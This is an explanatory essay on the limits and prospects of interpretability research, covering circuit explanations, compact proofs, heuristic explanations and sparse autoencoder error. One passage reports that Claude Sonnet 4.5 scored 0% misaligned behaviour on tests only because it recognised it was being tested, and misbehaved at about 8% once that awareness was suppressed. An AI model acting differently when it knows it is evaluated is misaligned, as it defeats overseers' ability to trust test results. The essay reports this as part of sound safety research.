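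Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This argument is only partly reassuring, since people built the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produced. Potts accepts that current approaches may fail but expects researchers to find others.

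Better evidence comes from newer circuits, which are simpler than earlier ones. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the aim of understanding networks fully. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and did not cover the feed-forward layers. Gao's team at OpenAI has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, not just examples of the task.

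Gao's team got these circuits by training new models with sparse connections. The result therefore shows that a network can perform such tasks in a simple way, but not that existing networks do. Gao expects the technique can be extended to existing models. The essay also concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

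Both sides can cite the error of SAEs. Google DeepMind's team report that it is significant and shows no sign of going away, but also that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. So at least part of the residue consists of features that a better tool can extract. The fourth premise could still hold. If halving the error always takes a dictionary 100 times larger, then reducing the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.1 to 0.0125, which is three halvings, takes a dictionary a million times larger. Most of that residue would then remain in practice, even though none of it would be irreducible in principle.

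### Weather, drivers and missing layers

Much of the argument's appeal comes from analogies. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that AI researchers should not start from the smallest parts either. But forecasters still explain the weather by its parts, using computer models that divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how neighbouring cells affect one another. The analogy therefore supports studying components larger than single neurons, as researchers already do when they study features and circuits. Averaging over molecules also works well because the molecules of a gas are interchangeable, unlike the weights of a network.

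Their second analogy is with people who cannot explain their own choices. Drivers often cannot say why they took one parking space and not the next, because countless subconscious factors played a part. The philosopher Michael Polanyi put it as "we know more than we can tell". But this example shows only the limits of self-report. An observer who watched a driver park a thousand times, while varying the shade and the distance to the exit, might find that two factors explain nearly every choice, or that hundreds do. The analogy applies better to asking a language model to explain itself than to measuring its activations. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know a network's training data and all its weights, and can run any experiment on it with complete access to the results. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable. But access does not make a complicated mechanism simple, and researchers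 have had full access to networks all along without eliminating the residue.

The third analogy is really an experimental finding. Models often behave much as before after researchers remove whole layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a sign that individual components reveal less than the organisation between them. Redundancy would produce the same result. Suppose two components both compute the number $x$, and the network outputs the larger of their two values:

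$$a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad y = \max(a, b)$$

For any positive $x$, setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to zero changes it from $x$ to 0. Removing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the explanation fits on one line. The parity of 1,000 bits is different, because overwriting a single bit with a random value makes the output no better than a guess. A network that still works after losing a layer is clearly not this sensitive to a single change.

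Redundancy makes explanations harder to test, because other components can make up for an ablated one. Google DeepMind's team lists this self-repair among the reasons full reverse engineering still seems far off. Testing every pair of 1,000 components takes 499,500 experiments, and testing every group of three takes about 166 million.

### Whether higher-level patterns avoid the problem

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Such a pattern is usually a direction in activation space, and so is each entry in an SAE's dictionary. The main difference is that in representation engineering people choose the concept first, whereas an SAE finds directions without being given a concept. According to *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum reply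 to the essay, there is no reason why researchers could not use both.

A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, supports the recommendation as practical advice. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but only because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind's team use the case to argue that partial understanding is enough for many purposes. They also note, though they think it unlikely, that the direction may have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Ruling that out would require understanding in more detail what the direction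 does.

Kästner and Crook agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole. Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, they think researchers reach that understanding through coordinated mechanistic work. After decomposition and localisation, researchers put the components back together to see whether they behave like the original system. In their view, unconnected findings about single decisions would not provide an understanding of the whole.

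Higher-level patterns are useful only if they depend little on the details beneath them. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* suggests that networks may have such patterns, much as an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing how its crystals are arranged. Checking a model for deception might then require examining only the few high-level components active at each token. The essay offers this as a plausible story, not a prediction. The recommendation to study higher-level patterns relies on a similar independence from detail. The more strictly one takes the first premise, the less likely that independence is, because if countless weak interactions all matter, a summary that ignores them will go wrong too. *The limited upside of interpretability* largely accepts this. Following Beckage and colleagues, it warns that complex systems may have too many parts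 to trace and too few similar ones to average, and it expects reliable high-level predictions to be limited in scope.

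## How short an explanation of a network can be

The size of a file sets only an upper limit on how long a description of its contents has to be. Yet the claim that no graspable set of components could reproduce a network's behaviour often rests on the network's size. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of today's advanced models fill terabytes (a terabyte is a billion kilobytes), and they doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or around a paragraph.

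### Description length

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three senses in which an explanation can be simple: the number of entities it posits, the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down for a reader with given background knowledge.

Take two tables, each with 100 rows and 100 columns numbered from 0 to 99, whose entries are whole numbers from 0 to 198. In one table every entry is random. In the other, every entry is the sum of its row and column numbers. Stored entry by entry, they are equally large:

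$$10{,}000 \times \log_2 199 \approx 76{,}400 \text{ bits}$$

Listing every entry in the addition table takes about 9.5 kilobytes. The rule "the entry in row a, column b is a + b" replaces the whole table with 37 characters, or 296 bits. The random table almost certainly has no such rule, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables. Fewer than one random table in 100,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits.

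Suppose someone overwrites 100 entries of the addition table with random numbers. The shortest description is then the rule plus a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 21 bits, 13 for its position and 8 for its value, so the full description comes to roughly 2,400 bits. The rule alone is right for about 99% of the entries, but the list of exceptions is seven times as long as the rule. A network could similarly have a short explanation for most of what it does and a much longer one for the rest.

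### What the explanation has to cover

The argument from size mixes up three different demands on an explanation. If the explanation has to cover everything a language model does, a kilobyte is certainly too little. A model that can recite 1,000 unrelated ten-digit phone numbers needs about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, to store them, and no rule will shorten that.

An explanation of one behaviour can leave out unrelated things the network has learned. The short account of curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, did not have to cover how the model recognises dogs.

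People can also use an explanation that is far too long to remember by looking up the parts they need, as they do with an atlas. An explanation with ten million entries of 100 bytes each would take up a gigabyte, but if only 50 entries matter for a given input, the reader needs just five kilobytes of it. A long list of heuristics might work this way, provided each entry means the same thing regardless of what the other entries are doing. If thousands of weak interactions affect every output, the reader will have to look up thousands of entries each time.

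### Proofs about a small transformer

One way to measure an explanation's value is by how much work it saves. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no feed-forward layer and 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

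The explanation is short. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so if the inputs are 5, 20, 40 and 41, then 41 receives about 77% of the attention and 40 nearly all the rest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team set the order-dependent part of the attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The head does not reliably copy numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on about 0.01% of inputs.

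The team then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a given model's accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. They also counted how many numbers would still have to be specified to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct.

| Proof | Operations | Numbers left to fill in | Accuracy guaranteed |
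|---|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Use the division into attention, copying and a direct path | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one averaging step | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

Running every input means checking 64⁴, or 16.8 million, sequences. The 34-million-operation proof avoids most of these by using a theorem that this kind of transformer must be right on a full sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, each with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs consider parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each, so they don't have to go through every set of three numbers.

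Assuming the worst case for each part of a model separately weakens the guarantee. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, which guarantee only that the total is at least −10. The averaging step in the table reduces this loss. If a part depends mainly on one variable, one can move its average for each value of that variable into the other part's calculation before taking the worst case. Knowing which parts barely vary thus doubled the guaranteed accuracy, with a proof of about the same length.

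Gross and colleagues also found that short proofs that treated attention as depending only on size tended to give better guarantees for models in which this was closer to the truth. So a more accurate explanation supported a better guarantee from a proof of the same length.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies what it calls structureless noise as an obstacle to short proofs. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, each close to a very simple one. The leftover errors are small, and in the real model they stay small after multiplication. But without multiplying out the full matrices, which is the work a short proof is meant to avoid, the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. The same thing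 happens with addition. If 10,000 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1, but in the worst case it is 100.

The team suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, part of a network's residue would be hard to compress even though it barely affects the output. That supports critics who doubt that anyone will be able to guarantee a model's behaviour. A short explanation may still be accurate about what the model normally does, and in these transformers it was very accurate. But they were about as easy a case as possible, with one layer and a task the researchers had chosen, and the team still could not shorten the proof's section on copying by much.

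### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund this work, concluded that provable guarantees will not work for large networks. Jacob Hilton argues in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, and that an absence of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though there is good informal reason to expect it, because the digits look random and nobody has found a pattern.

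ARC's alternative, the heuristic explanation, uses the same kind of reasoning. It treats parts as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and gives a best estimate that later discoveries may change. ARC wrote one for the transformers that pick the largest number. It roughly follows the 95.3% proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its figures came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proof's did, but, being estimates, they can be wrong.

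Hilton also proposed surprise accounting, which scores such explanations in bits. The score is the length of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once one accepts it, and lower is better. Hilton's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Length | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
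| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation makes clear that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, so the output is always "something or its opposite", which is always true. The pattern of NOT gates saved less than a tenth of a bit when Hilton added it, yet the complete explanation depends on it. So a short explanation that nobody has completed may exist even if new findings barely reduce the residue for a long time. Critics who infer from slow progress that no such explanation exists would need to rule out this possibility.

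Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

ARC wants a heuristic explanation to be a formal description that an algorithm can use to estimate how a network behaves. The explanation may be as large as the network, and people need not be able to understand it. ARC's researchers believe that networks in general contain structures too complex for people to understand fully, according to the group's *Competing with sampling*, which covers its work in 2025. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, and estimating it by trial would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply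 the results.

So far the method works best on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It calculates the average output from the weights, without running the network, and in some cases matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Random weights are as incompressible as the random table, but the average of that table's entries is almost certain to lie between 97 and 101. Likewise, a network's average output can be predictable even if the network is impossible to summarise in detail. ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks, which are harder because the algorithm ignores correlations that training can make important.

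Complete explanations of trained networks are very rare. ARC has published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge to the field. The largest one its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*.

### Searching for a small circuit

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 neurons are enough to reproduce its output on some input. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether a cleverer search can always avoid trying most of them. It covers feed-forward networks, which transformers contain.

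Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's output on a single input is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can do this for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is even harder. With 100 on-off inputs, testing one candidate by brute force takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and in general it also remains hard when a circuit close to the smallest is good enough.

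These results are about the worst case. Every fast method will fail on some networks, but training may or may not produce such networks. The single-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, an NP-complete problem that existing programs often solve well in practice. Still, Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against optimism, since current search methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour. The results concern how hard it is to find small circuits, and give no reason to think that small circuits do not exist.

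A more modest search is easy. It removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, then puts the last one back. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs. The remaining circuit reproduces the output and would fail to do so without the restored neuron, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a widely used automated method, which also removes components one by one, gets useful results because it solves roughly this easier problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes another fast method, which needs computation that grows with about the square of the number of locations examined in the model. Neither method guarantees the smallest circuit.

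### When several explanations fit

A short explanation that fits a network perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers who start with a proposed algorithm can find several circuits in the network that match it, and those who start with a circuit can find several algorithms that match it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) builds on this result.

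The two-neuron network for exclusive-or can be described equally well in two ways. In the first, it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are, which is $h_1 - 2h_2$. In the second, it computes OR and AND and subtracts AND from OR. This is the same output written as $(h_1 - h_2) - h_2$, since $h_1 - h_2$ is 1 whenever at least one input is on and $h_2$ is 1 only when both are. The two accounts are compatible here because each follows from the other by algebra.

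Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research teams, led by Chughtai and Stander, who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for what appears to be the same model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that the choice of method can also affect which circuit researchers find. The difficulty is that networks have too many explanations in terms of their parts, rather than none. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the real mechanism, and two explanations that match on every tested input may differ on a new one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest weighing accuracy against complexity, which helps when one explanation is much simpler than its rival. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves open whether researchers should expect a single correct description.

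Sun and Toneva ask an easier question, whether two networks work the same way. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task, and compare the activations. The score is 1 if a network's variants resemble the other network as much as they resemble the original, and 0 if they always resemble the original more.

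Researchers tested a score for how similar two networks' algorithms are, using transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so the score picked up differences that accuracy alone would have missed.

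It also gave sensible results for real language models on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between the families, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The test cannot determine which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and it requires researchers to already know which components matter.

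If a small model and a large one do a task in the same way, however, researchers need to explain only the small one. The test gave that result for Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. This bears on a sceptical position described by Potts, that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. Earlier work on the Pythia models found that larger ones used more components for this task, though the algorithm stayed the same. A description of the algorithm would therefore not have to get longer as the models grew, although a full list of the components would.

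## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Residue is easiest to measure in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because subtracting the reconstructed activation from the real one gives the error on any input. Researchers often call what SAEs miss "dark matter", but they use the phrase in two ways. Chris Olah means features so rare that it may be impossible to extract them, while Engels and colleagues mean the part of the activations' variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

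A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss many features and still leave little variance unexplained. Suppose a network has a billion features, each present on one token in a trillion, and the SAE misses all of them. About one token in 1,000 contains one of these features. Even if the feature supplies a tenth of the activation's variance on that token, missing all billion adds only about 0.0001 to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Random noise in the activations, on the other hand, raises the FVU even when no feature is missing.

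### Features too rare to extract

In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah argued that sparse autoencoders may be missing a very large number of rare features. Anthropic had recently found 13 million features in its model Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which of its streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. Covering them would take at least 100 times as many features, or more than a billion, and each would be much rarer than the ones already found. Claude could also answer questions about who Olah was, but the team was a long way from finding a feature for him. There may also be features for memorised passages, which could be numerous and extremely rare.

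Rare features are hard to extract because an SAE learns its directions from examples. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. A feature present on one token in 10 billion would appear about four times in that much text. Olah thought that features below some frequency might stay out of reach without a method orders of magnitude more efficient. Researchers would then have to study them indirectly, as astronomers study dark matter.

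The estimate assumes that a network has a separate feature for each thing it has learned. A network might instead represent a particular coffee shop by combining features for coffee shops, for the neighbourhood and for the words in the shop's name, all of which a dictionary may already contain. The weights would still have to store the facts about the shop, but the shop would not need its own feature. Claude's local knowledge is therefore only indirect evidence for a billion missing features. Olah also notes that features matter less when they are rare. This does little to answer critics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott, who worry most about what models do in rare cases.

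### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and smaller models. Each SAE kept a fixed number of directions active at a time. In large SAEs, many directions stop activating during training. For example, only 12 million of the 34 million directions in one of Anthropic's SAEs were still in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the unused share to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million directions, by changing how it was initialized and adding a loss term to reactivate unused directions.

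The error fell smoothly as dictionaries grew, roughly as a power of the number of directions $n$. But the curve fitted much better when the team added a constant, a level that the error approaches but never goes below. For GPT-4 with 128 active directions, their fitted formula comes to

$$\text{FVU} \approx 2.14\, n^{-0.221} + 0.177$$

The same formula gives these values for two levels of sparsity:

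| Active directions | FVU with 131,000 directions | FVU with 16.8 million | FVU with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removes about a third of the error. With 128 active directions, getting within 0.01 of the error floor would take a dictionary of tens of billions of directions. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

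The floor is extrapolated from the SAE sizes that Gao and colleagues tested. It can't be a mathematical limit, because a dictionary with a direction for every possible activation would have no error. The critics' fourth premise is that better methods will not shrink the residue enough, and the finding supports this only for the method of making the same kind of SAE larger.

### How much of GPT-4 survived

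To see how much the error matters, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with their largest SAE's reconstruction of it. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on the scale that Bricken and colleagues used, where setting the activations to zero scores 0%. Gao and colleagues considered this scale misleading, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

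"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposes measuring reconstruction quality by how much training compute is recovered. A language model's loss falls predictably with more training compute, so one can replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, measure the loss, and look up how much compute it would take to train a model to that loss. For GPT-4, the result was 10% of its original training compute.

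The two figures are compatible, as an example with invented losses shows. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, the model with rebuilt activations has 2.12, and the model with a zeroed stream has 8.80. The rebuilt version recovers

$$\frac{8.80 - 2.12}{8.80 - 2.00} \approx 98.2\%$$

of the difference. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.12, the same reconstruction has a compute recovered of 10%.

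Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in training compute. The result therefore doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features or mechanisms. But it covers only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and passages of 64 tokens. Reconstructing the activations at many layers would probably raise the loss more.

The figure also fully counts the contribution of directions that nobody can describe. In a stricter test on GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues replaced each direction's real values with values predicted from a short description listing word patterns that activate it. The resulting model did better than one that predicts each word only from the one before it. That is a weak baseline, though the descriptions could express only very simple patterns.

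### Errors that a linear formula can predict

Engels and colleagues studied what the error consists of. They took published SAEs for three models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted their formulas on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

First they predicted the size of the error. A weighted sum of the activation's entries typically explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and less in the first and last few layers. This would be expected if the error consisted largely of features missing from the dictionary. For example, if two missing features have directions at right angles and always appear with strengths 3 and 2, the error's squared length is 9 + 4 = 13 when both are present. Adding 3 times the activation's component along the first direction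 to 2 times its component along the second also gives 13, and the same weights correctly give 9 or 4 when only one feature is present. The prediction becomes less exact if the strengths vary or the directions overlap.

Next they predicted the error vector itself, using the best linear map from activation to error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, and less for larger dictionaries. Missing features would explain this too. If an SAE has no direction for a feature, and nothing else in the dictionary overlaps with it, the error always includes the activation's component along the missing direction, which is a linear function of the activation. Because the rebuilt vectors were about 10% too short, the team also checked whether the map might only be predicting the missing length. In that case its predictions would have pointed almost the same way as the activations,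 but the cosine between them was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees.

The linear map splits the error into a part that it predicts and a part that it does not, which the team calls nonlinear error. For SAEs with about 60 active directions in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the total error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant. Assuming that these trends continue, the team divided the error into three parts. With invented numbers, suppose the FVU is now 0.30, its floor is 0.22, and the nonlinear part accounts for 0.15:

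- absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn, account for 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08;
- linear error that remains at any size accounts for 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07;
- nonlinear error accounts for 0.15.

The same pattern held for individual tokens. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, and their improvement came mainly from reducing the linear part of the error. In other layers, however, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, and it also shrank when more directions could be active at once.

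### Errors that the autoencoder itself makes

Engels and colleagues describe an SAE's error as the sum of three things: features it has not learned, dense activity that no small set of directions can capture, and mistakes in estimating the features it has learned. They suspect that nonlinear error consists mostly of these estimation mistakes, in which case much of the persistent error would come from the SAE rather than the language model.

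They tested this idea on activations whose composition they knew. These were an SAE's own reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, and they passed them through the SAE again with random noise added. Noise added to the input, which imitates dense activity, had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of dense activity and 0.14 with their estimate of the SAE's mistakes. Noise added to the output, which imitates mistakes, had a correlation of 0.10 with the estimate of dense activity and 0.90 with the estimate of mistakes. The method failed on sums of entirely random directions, even without noise, so it depends on real features resembling the ones the SAE has learned.

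Other tests suggested that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than linear error. Its size was harder to predict from the activations. A new SAE trained only on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on linear error, and its directions scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are consistent but small. The nonlinear error still contains a good deal of structure, since the new SAE explained 41% of its variance.

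The nonlinear part of the error affects what the model does. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstructed activations improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The first of two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error replaced the encoder with a better but slower search for the best combination of directions from the existing dictionary. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, which suggests that the nonlinear error does not come mainly from the encoder choosing badly among good directions. The directions themselves could still be slightly wrong.

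The other remedy used SAEs for the layers that feed into the residual stream. Their outputs predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. The rebuilt activation predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, which is less impressive than it looks because the definition of nonlinear error includes the rebuilt activation.

### How 99.96% explained can hide a third

The usual measure can also make the error look far too small. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models, many of which have massive activations, meaning extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values concentrate the variance of the activations along one direction, which in the middle layers accounts for roughly 70% to 99.9% of the total, depending on the model.

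An SAE's total error is a weighted average of its error along this direction and its error everywhere else. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, $w$ is 0.99888. The SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Elsewhere it leaves 33% of the variance unexplained, which gives

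$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx 0.00112 \times 0.330 \approx 0.00037$$

The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside one direction. If $w$ is the share of the total variance in that direction, the unexplained fraction of the total is smaller than the unexplained fraction outside that direction by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$, which here is nearly 900.

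The remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training, let the SAE learn the rest, and add the direction back to the result. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with corrected ones that also had 64 active directions:

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU elsewhere | FVU elsewhere after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |
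| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

The correction removed a third of the hidden error in Qwen and nearly halved the damage from inserting the rebuilt activations into the model. Without it, the SAE used about 63 of its 64 active directions to rebuild the dominant one on tokens with massive activations, leaving about one for everything else. The correction also made separate training runs agree much better on which features matter most. In the other models for which Delisle and Tan report reconstruction error, it removed only 0.8% to 4.9% of the hidden error. Even with the correction, the SAEs left 11% to 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

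These SAEs were small, with four directions for every dimension of the residual stream, so larger ones would leave less unexplained. In one set of GPT-2 experiments, doubling the dictionary reduced the hidden FVU from 0.149 to 0.131. The SAEs also did much better than principal component analysis (PCA), so they had found real structure. With 64 components chosen separately for each token, PCA left 47% of Qwen's remaining variance unexplained.

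The earlier results do not depend on this flaw in the measure. In the published SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, the hidden error was 2% to 5% larger than the total. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before training, which largely removes the effect. On one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the error elsewhere was 10.9 times the total without rescaling and 1.03 times with it. So massive activations do not explain the floor that Gao and colleagues found.

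### Curved features

Some features may not correspond to single directions. The days of the week, for instance, form a cycle, which a network could represent as a circle in two dimensions. Researchers call a curved, multidimensional feature like this a feature manifold. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier study led by Engels that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), among others, have argued that some of a network's structure is hard to split into a few directions.

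An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can use directions that point right, left, up and down, with two active at a time, and reconstruct every point exactly. Or it can use evenly spaced directions, like the spokes of a wheel, with only the nearest one active. Four spokes leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5% and 24 leave 0.6%. Adding spokes reduces the error, but someone reading a dictionary of 24 narrow features might not notice the circle.

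Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could use so many directions for curved features that it leaves out rarer features. Suppose a curved feature is present on one token in ten, and another direction for it would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average reduction is 0.0001 per token. A direction for a new feature present on one token in 100,000 might reduce the loss by 1 each time, but that averages only 0.00001 per token. The SAE therefore lowers its loss more by adding another direction for the curved feature.

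Their model assumes that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a curved feature with $n$ directions is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in step with the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only about 126 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million features, because the curved feature took up nearly all the other directions.

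Curved features could thus contribute to both kinds of dark matter, because the SAE would miss rare features and its error would fall very slowly. When $\beta$ is 0.05, making the dictionary ten times larger reduces the loss by only 11%. Over the range of sizes that researchers can train, the loss curve would therefore be hard to distinguish from one that levels off above zero.

Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 directions on spheres with many dimensions, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. Every point on such a sphere is equally far from the centre, but real features vary in strength as well as in kind. When the team let the distance from the centre vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra directions after about two per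 dimension, as with the right, left, up and down directions for the circle.

Michaud and colleagues also searched real dictionaries for directions that point almost the same way as their neighbours, as they should if many directions covered one curved feature. They found very few in SAEs for Gemma 2. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100, but in the one the team examined closely, which had about 262,000 directions, one member of each pair never activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. An SAE for the vision model Inception v1 had more near-duplicates, though these might be copies of the same feature. The team leaves open whether curved features take up most of today's dictionaries, but its evidence counts against this.

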